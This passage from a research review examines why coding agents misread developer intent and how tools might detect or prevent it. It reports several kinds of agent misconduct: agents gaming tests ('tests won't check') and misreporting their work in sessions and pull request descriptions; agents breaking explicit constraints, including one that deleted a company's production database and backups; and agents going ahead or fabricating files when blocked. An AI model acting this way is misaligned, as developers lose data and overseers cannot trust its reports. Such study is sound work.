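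It is less clear why the models made false claims about existing code. Abdelsalam and colleagues showed that a misleading cue can make a model wrong about what code does, so some of these claims could have the same origin, but Wang and colleagues didn't study the cause. In the Flipt case, the model inferred from a method's name that the program would call it, but the name was accurate.

Some of the defects didn't come from a mistaken belief. One Qwen model wrote a patch by hand and gave the number of new lines as 77 instead of 81, so the submitted file was incomplete. In another case, the agent left a known side effect in its code because "tests won't check", and the patch passed. Leaving it in is closer to disregarding intent than to misreading it.

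A larger study of older models, *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), also found that agents often act on false assumptions. It examined 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The runs came from seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Annotators identified the error that caused each run to fail. In 30.7% of runs it was an unverified assumption about the task or the environment, in 24.0% a lack of knowledge, and in 14.9% neglect of an explicit requirement of the task.

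The first category combines beliefs about intent with beliefs about the computer, and the examples that Zhao and colleagues describe concern the computer. In one, GPT-5 tried to enter a project's folder. The command failed without printing an error, and GPT-5 treated this as success. It then built a website in the wrong place, and the first error appeared 21 steps later. As with the pyflow test command, the agent had correct information about what to do but no reliable sign that it hadn't done it.

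The neglected requirements are also hard to count as misreadings, because the category doesn't separate requirements the model misunderstood from those it forgot or gave too little weight. Neither study therefore shows what share of all failures came from misread intent, but both suggest that wrong beliefs about code and its environment matter at least as much.

### Requests that leave requirements out

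People rarely describe a task as fully as SWE-bench Pro does, so the 5.5% error rate for requirements would probably be higher in ordinary use. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) examined 100 real sessions between users and coding agents. In 56 of them, the first request didn't cover everything the task turned out to need. According to the paper, what the agent had already seen was enough to infer 52% of the useful requirements that users added later. An agent that missed those may have misread the evidence, but it didn't have the evidence to infer the rest.

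Mohammadi and colleagues tested what agents do when information they need is missing. They gave agents a task in which several Python files depended on numbers stored in other files, then deleted those other files. The correct response was to say that the task couldn't be completed. Claude Opus did so in all eight of its trials, and Claude Sonnet in two of eight. GPT-5 in Codex CLI never did. Across all six models, only 17 of 46 trials ended with the agent reporting that it was blocked. In most of the other trials, the agent went ahead anyway, and in three trials Claude Haiku created a missing file.

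A missing number is easier to recognise than a missing requirement, because the program refers to a file that isn't there. An agent that guesses the number anyway seems likely to guess when a request only leaves a preference unstated. Models vary, though, and it is encouraging that some can recognise that the number is missing and say so.

Requirements can also be present in a project's history but hard to piece together. *Take It From Here* (2026) describes a benchmark in which an agent takes over a project and must work out from past messages which requirements still apply. With the full history available, GPT-6 Astra selected 92% of the messages that the benchmark counts as relevant, but only 23% of the messages it selected were relevant. An agent that selects so many irrelevant messages may find a requirement along with earlier versions that the client has since abandoned.

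Agents also lost requirements they had already found. In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 had recorded that a circuit board needed eight mounting holes of a certain size. The client then asked to move the battery connector to the back. When the model updated its record, it left out the whole mechanical layout, including the holes, although the client hadn't withdrawn any of it.

*SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark of longer sessions with a simulated user, has separate categories for requirements that an agent forgot, misinterpreted or never received. The mounting holes count as a forgotten requirement, because Opus had read the client's wishes correctly a moment earlier. A later step that relied on the updated record would have no sign that the board had ever needed them.

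## Evidence from pull requests, session logs and developers

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the task and knew the right answer. Records of ordinary use rarely include a right answer, but they show when people objected to an agent's work and sometimes why.

### Refused pull requests

Much of the evidence comes from AIDev, a collection of 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub in the first seven months of 2025. Horikawa and colleagues used it to study refactoring. Most studies of rejected pull requests use only the 33,596 pull requests in AIDev that were made to projects with at least 100 GitHub stars.

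Among the closed pull requests studied in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026), developers merged 85.8% of those from OpenAI's Codex, 55.0% of those from GitHub Copilot and 82.6% of those written by people. The paper's figures imply that projects refused about 23% of the agents' pull requests overall, or 42% excluding Codex, which wrote two thirds of them. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) offers a closer comparison with human work, in which projects merged 475 of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code and 516 of 567 written by people.

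A refused pull request doesn't necessarily mean the agent misread anything. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, sampled 600 refused pull requests, of which 562 were still accessible, and assigned each a main reason. The last column of the table relates their categories to developer intent.

| Main reason for refusal | Pull requests | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
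| No meaningful human response | 228 | unknown |
| Duplicate of other work | 142 | coordination |
| Failed builds or tests | 99 | the code |
| Unwanted feature | 24 | possibly intent |
| Incorrect, or solved the wrong problem | 19 | the code or intent |
| Incomplete | 15 | the code |
| Only setup or configuration | 13 | neither |
| Agent misunderstood or didn't follow the reviewer | 9 | possibly intent |
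| Description reflected a misunderstanding of the task | 7 | possibly intent |
| Licence problem or wrong branch | 6 | neither |

At most 59 refusals could reflect a wrong guess about intent, which is 10% of all 562 and 18% of the 334 that had a meaningful human response. The true share is probably lower. One comment that Ehsani and colleagues quote as an example of an unwanted feature says only that the change was too large to review, and the category for conflicts with a reviewer combines agents that misunderstood an instruction with agents that didn't follow it.

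Studies with narrower categories found even fewer misreadings. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) examined 306 rejected bug fixes from four agents. It attributed two rejections to misunderstood requirements, 17 to an incorrect or incomplete fix and 21 to failed builds or tests. It found no clear reason for 151.

Missing explanations limit all of these counts. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, considered only pull requests with at least one human comment, but found no visible reason for 33.1% of the 353 rejections they inspected. Another 31.2% were for workflow reasons, such as duplicates or inactivity. Only 35.7% were clear failures by the agent, which the researchers recognised from failing checks or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. If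 an agent built the wrong feature but the code worked, there might be neither sign.

Projects also refuse unwanted changes from human contributors. In the sample that Nakashima and colleagues inspected, 1.8% of the agents' refused pull requests and 2.8% of the human ones added no value or were against the project's interests. The human figure represents only three pull requests, so the difference means little, but the study gives no reason to think that agents propose unwanted changes more often than people do.

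### Wrong changes that get merged

Counts of rejected changes leave out any misreading that a reviewer accepts. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no record of human review. Peralta and colleagues found that even among merged pull requests with a human comment, 79.1% showed no sign that a reviewer had requested a revision or added a correction. Many of these changes may have been right the first time, but reviewers may also have missed mistakes, as programmers often did when judging assertions in a study by Kaufman and colleagues.

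Researchers have tried to find bad merges by following the code afterwards. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites an analysis in which developers changed agents' code less often than human code, but more often to correct something. Other studies have conflicting results on whether agents' code or human code lasts longer. According to *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), the results of such comparisons depend on choices like how long researchers follow the code and how they identify who changed it. A correction also doesn't show whether the original author misread a requirement or made a coding error, and a misreading that nobody notices leads to no correction.

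### Descriptions that don't match the change

The description of a pull request tells the reviewer what the change is for. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with changes in 23,247 pull requests from AIDev. They calculated a score between 0 and 1 for each:

score = 0.3 × fit between length and amount of code + 0.4 × fit with the types of file changed + 0.3 × fit with the type of task

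A description that mentioned new tests lost points if no test file had changed. The 406 pull requests (1.7%) that scored below 0.61 counted as serious mismatches. The rate was 8.7% for Copilot and 0.4% for Devin.

To check the method, two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand. About 74% of those the method flagged were real mismatches, but it found only 55% of the mismatches in the sample, so the 1.7% is probably too low. The score also can't detect a false statement about behaviour. Suppose an agent deletes the special case for empty lists from `page_count` and describes the change as a simplification that preserves behaviour. The length, the file type and the kind of task would all fit, but the description would be wrong about whether behaviour changed, which is what the reviewer most needs to know.

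Gong and colleagues then classified 432 partial or serious mismatches by hand. In 45.4%, the description claimed changes that the agent hadn't made. In 22.0%, it understated the scope, and in 18.8%, it was incomplete or contained placeholder text.

Projects merged only 28.3% of the pull requests with a serious mismatch between description and code, compared with 80.0% of the others. The association remained after the researchers controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. They suggest that unreliable descriptions undermine trust. But some of these pull requests may have contained no finished work, which reviewers could reject without distrusting the description. The researchers advise reviewers to check that the change isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that some agents described a plan and then stopped. Copilot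 produced more than half of the mismatched pull requests, and projects merged only 3.4% of Copilot's.

The 115 mismatched pull requests that projects did merge could cause more trouble later. If a description claims a regression test that doesn't exist, the next developer may edit the function expecting a test to catch any mistake. If it leaves out a change in behaviour, a reviewer may not look for one. The description could also mislead a model that reviews the change, since false comments altered models' verdicts in the review experiments. After the merge, the description remains in the project's history, where people and agents look for evidence of what the developers wanted.

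Even when a pull request description accurately describes the code, the agent may have based both on the same wrong guess about what the developer wanted. The reviewer needs the original request to detect this.

### Corrections during real sessions

Session logs contain that request and the developer's reaction to the result. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public repositories. The developers had worked either in a code editor or at the command line, mostly with Cursor or Claude Code where the log identified the agent. The researchers counted a breakdown only if the developer objected to something or corrected it:

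1. GPT-5.4 read each whole session and recorded possible breakdowns, with quotations as evidence. It found 29,896.
2. In a second pass, the model removed those that the quotations didn't support, such as cases where the developer had never objected. This left 16,118.
3. Two people checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.
4. The model labelled each episode by what went wrong, why, what it cost and how it ended. Its labels for what went wrong matched those of human experts in 84% of a sample, and its labels for the cause in 72%.

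An episode could have more than one label, so the percentages in the table add up to more than 100.

| What went wrong | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent violated an explicit constraint | 38.3% |
| It misread the developer's intent | 27.0% |
| It misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| It wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| It misdiagnosed the project or a technical problem | 11.6% |
| It did more than the developer had asked | 10.2% |
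| It ran a malformed command | 2.9% |

The 27.0% comes to about 4,300 misreadings, roughly one for every five sessions. In one session, a developer asked "could we paginate?" and the agent added a page that loads more items as the user scrolls. The developer then asked how to get to the next page. In another, a developer asked why a slide was in landscape format. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the slide's proportions, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in widescreen landscape.

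The constraint violations are harder to classify. Tang and colleagues attribute 73.7% of them to the agent not following an instruction it had clearly received. The agent may have forgotten the instruction or given it too little weight, but the log contains no sign of a misunderstanding. If most of these labels are right, developers objected more often to agents breaking instructions than to agents misreading them.

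In 90.5% of all episodes, the breakdown only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust. In another 8.4%, the agent caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse.

Only 9.3% of episodes had a resolution visible in the log. In 91.5% of those resolved episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 3.0% it corrected itself. Tang and colleagues conclude that safety depends on developers watching the agent. That may be true, but the study's method makes self-correction look rarer than it is, because it doesn't count cases where the agent notices its misreading before the developer objects.

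Wrong guesses can go uncounted, because a developer who silently fixes the code or gives up leaves no objection in the log. Everyone in the study had chosen to publish their sessions, so the results may not hold for private company projects.

The measured rate of correction depends heavily on what counts as a correction. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* (2026), and Tang and colleagues took part of their data from an earlier release. Users in *SWE-chat* pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%, while Tang and colleagues found about one breakdown per 20 user turns in command-line sessions. Baumann and colleagues counted every correction, rejection and report of a failure, so neither the 45.7% nor the combined 50% is a rate of misreading. Tang and colleagues looked for distinct breakdowns, which can span several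 turns.

Baumann and colleagues also found that only 59.4% of the code that agents produced survived into commits, mainly because people chose not to commit the rest. They may have discarded code because the agent misunderstood them, because it didn't work, or because they had only wanted to try something. In the logs, agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification, which suggests that they leave many misunderstandings for users to discover.

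### How the sessions compare with the experiments

Wang and colleagues found that agents with detailed task statements made fewer false claims about requirements than about existing code. In real sessions, misread intent was more than twice as common as a wrong diagnosis of the project. The difference fits the idea that ordinary requests leave more for the agent to guess. It may also arise because developers can easily spot misread intent, such as the wrong kind of page navigation, while a wrong belief about the code can go unnoticed for a long time.

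Missing information seems to be a major cause of the misreadings. Tang and colleagues attributed 44.1% of them to underspecified requests, which resemble the prompts from which Haing and colleagues removed requirements. Tang's team merged contradictory instructions into the same category because they were so rare (0.11%).

That low figure covers contradictions in what developers told the agent, not conflicts between a comment and the code it describes, so it doesn't show that semantic conflicts are harmless. The session logs often lacked the project files that would reveal such a conflict, and the researchers couldn't determine the cause of 26.9% of episodes. The logs show that agents misread developers in ordinary work, but not whether misleading comments or names are responsible, as Abdelsalam and colleagues' argument requires.

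Misreadings are also more prominent in session logs than among the reasons for refusing pull requests, probably in part because developers correct many of them before opening a pull request. Another likely reason is that developers in a session have to explain what went wrong to get a better result, whereas maintainers can close a pull request without saying why.

### Surveys and incidents

Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that more than 49,000 people took the question-and-answer site's 2025 developer survey. The most common frustration, reported by 66%, was AI solutions that are "almost right, but not quite", according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*. The 66% doesn't measure how often AI tools misread intent, because the wording also covers code that does the right thing with a bug, and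 because the figure counts the people who have had the experience rather than how often they have it. Our World in Data cautions that the respondents are not a random sample, because frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey.

Public accounts of accidents don't fill the gap. Two include an explanation from the company involved, but neither shows that a misread instruction caused the accident.

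In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on cases where GPT-5.6 deleted users' files. Sottiaux said the model most commonly tried to redefine the setting for the user's home folder to create a temporary one, then deleted the home folder by mistake. This was an error in carrying out a command, and nothing in the account suggests that the model inferred that the user wanted the files deleted.

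The other case involved PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had deleted the company's production database and its backups, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. SOFX's *AI coding agent wipes startup's entire database in nine seconds* reports that the agent had instructions never to guess or take destructive actions, and that it later admitted guessing. On that account, the agent broke a clear rule. An agent's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its action, but this one doesn't suggest that the agent misread what it was asked to do.

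In one case from the session logs, a developer wanted users to be able to log in without a password. The agent's configuration change replaced the store of user accounts, and the developer complained that this had destroyed existing data. Tang and colleagues classify the episode as a violated constraint, although they write that the agent should have inferred the constraint once the data loss became visible. The published excerpt doesn't show whether the agent failed to infer that the developer wanted to keep the accounts or didn't know that its change would delete them.

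## Trials of ways to detect or prevent a misreading

Researchers have tested tools for correcting false comments before they mislead a model, tools that have the model ask what the developer wants instead of guessing, and tools that make the model write out its reading of the developer's intent so that somebody can check it.

### Finding outdated comments when code changes

Comments often become wrong when a developer changes a method but not its comment. A detector that runs before the change enters the project can compare the old code, the new code and the comment. *CCISolver* (Zhong, Huo and colleagues, 2025) combines such a detector for Java with a language model that rewrites the comments the detector flags.

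Zhong and colleagues first examined the data used to train earlier detectors of outdated comments. In that data, a comment is labeled outdated if a developer edited it together with the code. The researchers inspected 600 such comments and found that 274 (45.7%) hadn't contradicted the new code. In most of these cases, the developer had only added or removed details. They then built a cleaner dataset, in which a comment counts as outdated only if at least two of three language models classified it as contradicting the code.

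On this collection, 89.8% of the comments CCISolver flagged were outdated, and it found 89.3% of all the outdated comments. For GPT-4o, the figures were 84.8% and 80.9%, even though it was one of the three models whose votes had determined the labels.

*Larger Is Not Always Better* (Nguyen, Bui and Nguyen, 2025) improved on this by giving the detector a more structured description of each change. The description labels every piece of code as added, deleted, replaced or kept, and separates the old code from the new. A comment that fits the old code but not the new is probably outdated. In one example, a method was changed to handle `AtmosphereRequest` objects instead of `HttpServletRequest` objects, but its comment still named the old type. Precision rose to 94.0%, and the detector found 92.8% of the outdated comments. Without the labels, precision was only about 90%. The model has about 110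 million parameters and needs little computing power, yet it outperformed three models with about 7 billion parameters that the researchers had trained on the same data.

Half the comments in the test set were outdated, which makes false alarms look rarer than they would be in practice. If only 10% of changes made a comment outdated and the detectors' error rates stayed the same, about half of CCISolver's alerts and about 64% of the newer detector's would be right.

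A detector can find a disagreement between a comment and its code but can't determine which is right. When CCISolver finds a conflict, its second model always rewrites the comment to match the code. Two of the researchers judged 65.3% of the rewritten comments correct in a sample of 150. Suppose the function `check` detects odd numbers, as its comment says, and somebody changes it by mistake to detect even numbers. The detector would rightly flag the conflict, but the rewriting model would change "odd" to "even" in the comment and remove the evidence of the mistake. Warning the developer and letting them decide which to correct is safer.

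Both detectors also examine only changes, and Nguyen and colleagues assume that each comment was right before the change. If `check` had the wrong comment from the start, neither detector would examine it until a later edit. A tool that checks existing functions, such as DocPrism, could find the error earlier.

*Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026) describes another way to compare existing documents with code. The method draws questions and answers from the code, such as what `check(4)` returns, and a language model answers the same questions from the document alone. In this example, the code returns True but the comment implies False, so the differing answers expose the conflict. Because the reference answers come from the code, a low score may mean that either the document or the program is wrong.

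### README files in active projects

Baek, Krampf and Pradel (2026), in *READU*, looked for errors in README files, tutorials and installation guides, which describe a whole project and not a single function. Their system examines each change to a project as follows:

1. A model discards changes that are unlikely to make any documentation wrong.
2. One agent compares the documentation with the rest of the project. Another compares it with outside facts, such as whether a download link works.
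3. A model rejects weak and duplicate alerts.
4. An agent writes a correction for each remaining alert.

The researchers ran READU on 6,000 recent changes to Linux, React, TensorFlow, Spring Boot, AutoGPT and Ollama. It raised 325 alerts, and 244 of them (75%) identified a real error introduced by the change. Codex Review, a general code review tool that uses the same language model, found 64 errors, and 63% of its alerts were correct.

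Of READU's 81 false alarms, 32 concerned plausible errors that predated the change, so they could still be useful. In another 18, the system had misread the code or the purpose of the change. Precision varied by project. In React, only 3 of 14 alerts were correct, partly because the system treated examples in the documentation as complete references.

Baek and colleagues didn't measure what share of the existing errors READU caught, because the total is unknown. READU missed at least 78 errors that one of two other tools caught, although some were only typos or formatting mistakes. It cost less than a cent and took less than a minute per change on average, so the time maintainers spend on false alarms would probably burden a project more than running the tool.

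The agent's correction was right for 217 of the 244 errors. The researchers also reported 66 errors to the projects, including some from an earlier run. Maintainers of Linux, Spring Boot and TensorFlow confirmed all 44 of the errors reported to them and had fixed 26. The other three projects hadn't responded. These confirmations are good evidence because the maintainers know what the documentation should say.

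README files may be an easier case than comments, because it is often clear which side is wrong. A broken download link is wrong whatever the developer wanted. In 81 of the 244 errors, though, the documentation gave values or behaviour that no longer matched the program. One README says that an image generator always uses 30 steps, while the code sets the default to 9. In such a case the code could be wrong, but READU instructs the repair agent to prefer editing the documentation.

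### Asking the developer

A developer can settle a question that no artifact answers, but the model first has to detect the ambiguity. An early system, *ClarifyGPT* (2023), generated several programs from the same request and asked for clarification if they behaved differently. This method cannot reveal an ambiguity when every program rests on the same assumption. In the experiment by Haing and colleagues, a model's solutions to a problem usually all met the hidden requirements or all violated them, so comparing them would often have failed to reveal the ambiguity.

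*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested how well eleven coding agents ask questions. GPT-4o made 750 programming tasks vague in three ways: by removing the goal, by removing technical requirements, and by replacing a precise term with a loose one. Three engineers checked the results. When an agent asked a question, a fixed script based on the original task supplied the answer.

GPT5-Coder recovered 95.1% of the missing requirements, taking 1.5 turns on average for each one. Claude Opus 4.1 recovered 93.0% in 1.9 turns. Aider, an editing tool running GPT-5, recovered only 39.6%, so the software around a model may matter as much as the model. Smaller differences are hard to interpret because the paper's text gives some gaps between the agents that are much larger than those in its results table.

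Counting turns measures only part of the work that questions create for a developer. An agent that asks ten questions in its first message gets the same score as one that asks a single precise question, if both obtain the missing requirement. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a reward-driven method for improving agents' questions, which could reduce this work.

Li and colleagues also measured how much the missing information affected GPT-4o's results. The model solved 8.9% of the vague tasks, averaged over the three kinds of vagueness, and 89.0% of the same tasks once the ambiguity was removed. The low score is unsurprising, since the engineers had checked that nobody could solve the vague tasks without making assumptions. The researchers supplied the missing information directly, so the comparison shows the most that asking questions could achieve. It apparently covered only short functions,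 because the 89.0% and the separate score for each kind of vagueness all correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 164, the size of HumanEval.

*Ambig-SWE* (2025) tested agents on larger programs, using a version of SWE-bench Verified with underspecified issue reports. Agents that interacted with a user performed up to 74% better than agents working alone. However, the models struggled to tell underspecified reports from clear ones. A model with this weakness will either interrupt developers unnecessarily or fail to ask when it should.

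These gains don't show how often agents would ask questions unprompted. ClarEval instructed every agent to ask, and *SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build new software for a client, also tells them to clarify important details. Ordinary sessions provide better evidence, and Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely asked questions in them. In Mohammadi and colleagues' experiment, agents also often went ahead when files they needed were missing.

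The simulated clients are also better informed than many real ones. In *SWE-Clar*, an agent with the complete requirements answers the questions, and a supervising agent checks that each reply is accurate and doesn't reveal requirements the coding agent never asked about. But a real developer may have forgotten why a function exists or may not have decided what it should do. ClarEval's tasks also have missing information but no conflicting information. One question about odd and even numbers would resolve the conflict in `check`, but the agent would have to notice the conflict first.

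### Writing out rival readings

Another approach is to have a model propose several readings of the developer's intent, then use tests or human judgment to choose between them. *Adversarial Reasoning for Repair Based on Inferred Program Intent* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents AdverIntent-Agent, a repair system that does this. GPT-4o reads a faulty class and its failing tests and describes what the faulty function should do. The system then prompts for what else the function might be for if that answer is wrong, until it has three readings. It writes tests for each reading, with the same inputs across readings but different expected results. The system replaces a new reading if its expected results differ from those of the first reading on less than a third of the tests.

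Suppose the system works on `check` in the earlier scenario, where the comment wrongly says "odd" and a model has copied the mistake into the test `assert check(3) == True`. With two of the readings, the procedure might go like this:

1. The system reads the comment and the failing test, and infers that `check` should detect odd numbers.
2. It asks for an alternative, and the model suggests even numbers.
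3. It writes tests with the inputs 3 and 4 for both readings. The expected results differ on 2 of 2 inputs, so the readings are 100% in conflict.
4. For the odd reading, it changes the 0 in the code to a 1. The even reading requires no change.
5. It runs the original test on both versions, and only the odd version passes.

| Input | Expected if the developer wants odd numbers | Expected if the developer wants even numbers | Result of the present code |
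|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | True | False | False |
| 4 | False | True | True |

The system considered the right reading but rejected it, because the original test came from the wrong comment. A developer who saw the table could correct this almost immediately. Ye and colleagues suggest that developers choose between readings in this way, but didn't test this. In their experiment, the original tests came with the benchmark bugs, so there was no risk that a model had written them from a misreading.

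AdverIntent-Agent correctly repaired 77 of 835 bugs in Defects4J 2.0 and 105 of 164 in HumanEval-Java, a collection of small functions with deliberately inserted bugs. Both totals were slightly higher than those of any earlier system in the comparison that also had to find the faulty code itself. When the researchers told it where the fault was, AdverIntent-Agent repaired 141 bugs in Defects4J and 140 in HumanEval-Java. RepairAgent, an earlier system, had repaired 164 of the Defects4J bugs with the same help.

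On a sample of 300 Defects4J bugs, the model's first reading matched the intent behind the developers' fix in 62.0% of cases, and at least one of the three readings matched in 81.7%. Adding the alternative readings raised the number of correct repairs from 36 to 43. Some of the seven extra repairs may have come from trying more patches.

The sample also shows that a correct reading is often not enough to repair a bug. The system had a matching reading for 245 bugs but repaired only 43. If the matches are reliable, most of the remaining difficulty was in finding and correcting the code. However, GPT-4o judged the matches and may have accepted readings that were only roughly right.

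The additional readings and tests require many tokens. AdverIntent-Agent used about 438,000 per bug, compared with 270,000 for RepairAgent and 127,000 for Cigar, another earlier system. Writing the tests used the largest share.

Zhang, Wang and Zhai (2025), in *Breaking the Myth*, tested a different way to make intent explicit. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to turn a method's description into an executable postcondition. The model sees the documentation and the declarations of the surrounding code, but not the method's body, so it can't copy mistakes from there. For `check`, it might require the result to be True exactly when `n` is odd. Running `check(4)` would violate that condition and expose the conflict. However, the model can still copy a mistake from the comment, and in this scenario it would flag correct code.

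Zhang and colleagues tested the model on 1,134 methods from Defects4J. On the first attempt, 43.0% of its postconditions compiled and passed the tests on the corrected code, close to GPT-4o's 44.0%. But even with ten attempts per method, the postconditions distinguished the faulty version from the corrected one for only 11.0% of the bugs. Many of those that passed were probably too weak to tell the two versions apart, as a condition that only requires some result to exist would be.

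Formal verification, which proves that a program satisfies a specification, has the same limitation. *SpecAgent* (2026) notes that a successful proof shows only that the program and specification are consistent, not that the specification is complete. Its system therefore has an agent look for weak or missing conditions after each proof.

### Checks that repeat the misreading

A generated test is weak evidence for a reading if both came from the same misreading, as the earlier calculation about comments and tests showed. The experiment by Ye and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often this could happen: for 55 of the 300 sampled bugs, none of the three readings matched the developers' intent. Any test that followed one of those readings could reject a correct patch.

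AdverIntent-Agent tries to catch bad tests by asking GPT-4o which assertions might be wrong. On Defects4J, this flagged 28.4% of the tests as unreliable. The check can catch a miscalculated expected value, but a model that confidently misreads the function's purpose is unlikely to flag a test based on that misreading.

A second look by the same model can help. Every part of READU used one inexpensive model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the step that reviews alerts cut false alerts from 180 to 81. Nearly all of the reduction came from alerts about errors that predated the change. The model could settle those by examining the change, without knowing what the developer wanted.

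The trials differ in where they got the right answer and how closely they resembled work on a real project.

| Trial | Source of the right answer | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Developers' edits to comments, filtered by three models, with 300 cases checked by people | Past changes to Java projects |
| Nguyen and colleagues | The same labels, and those of the older collection | Past changes to Java projects |
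| Baek and colleagues | The researchers' own judgments, and maintainers' replies to some reports | Recent changes to six active projects |
| Li and colleagues | The original task descriptions | Short programming tasks made vague by a model |
| Ye and colleagues | The benchmarks' tests and fixes, with the researchers' judgments | Past bugs in real projects, and small functions |
| Zhang and colleagues | Existing project tests | Past bugs in real projects |

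Every trial had some source of truth outside the tool it tested, but a team using the tool on new work would often lack one. Only Baek and colleagues reported a tool's findings to the maintainers of active projects. The remedies from earlier experiments have a similar limit. The filter that tests a reviewer's fix needs good tests, the one-sentence priority rule relies on the instruction file being out of date, and the researchers who corrected agents' false claims already knew what was wrong with the patches. Softer fixing instructions don't require anyone to know the right answer, but they leave the difficult issues for someone else to resolve.

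Developers could supply the missing answer by choosing between rival readings, but they may not choose reliably. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers recognised only about half of the incorrect postconditions. But those participants judged one condition at a time, and it may be easier to say whether `check(3)` should return True or False than to find the flaw in a condition that looks reasonable. Researchers could test this by showing some developers only a patch and others the patch with a pair of rival tests, then comparing how often each group notices a misreading.
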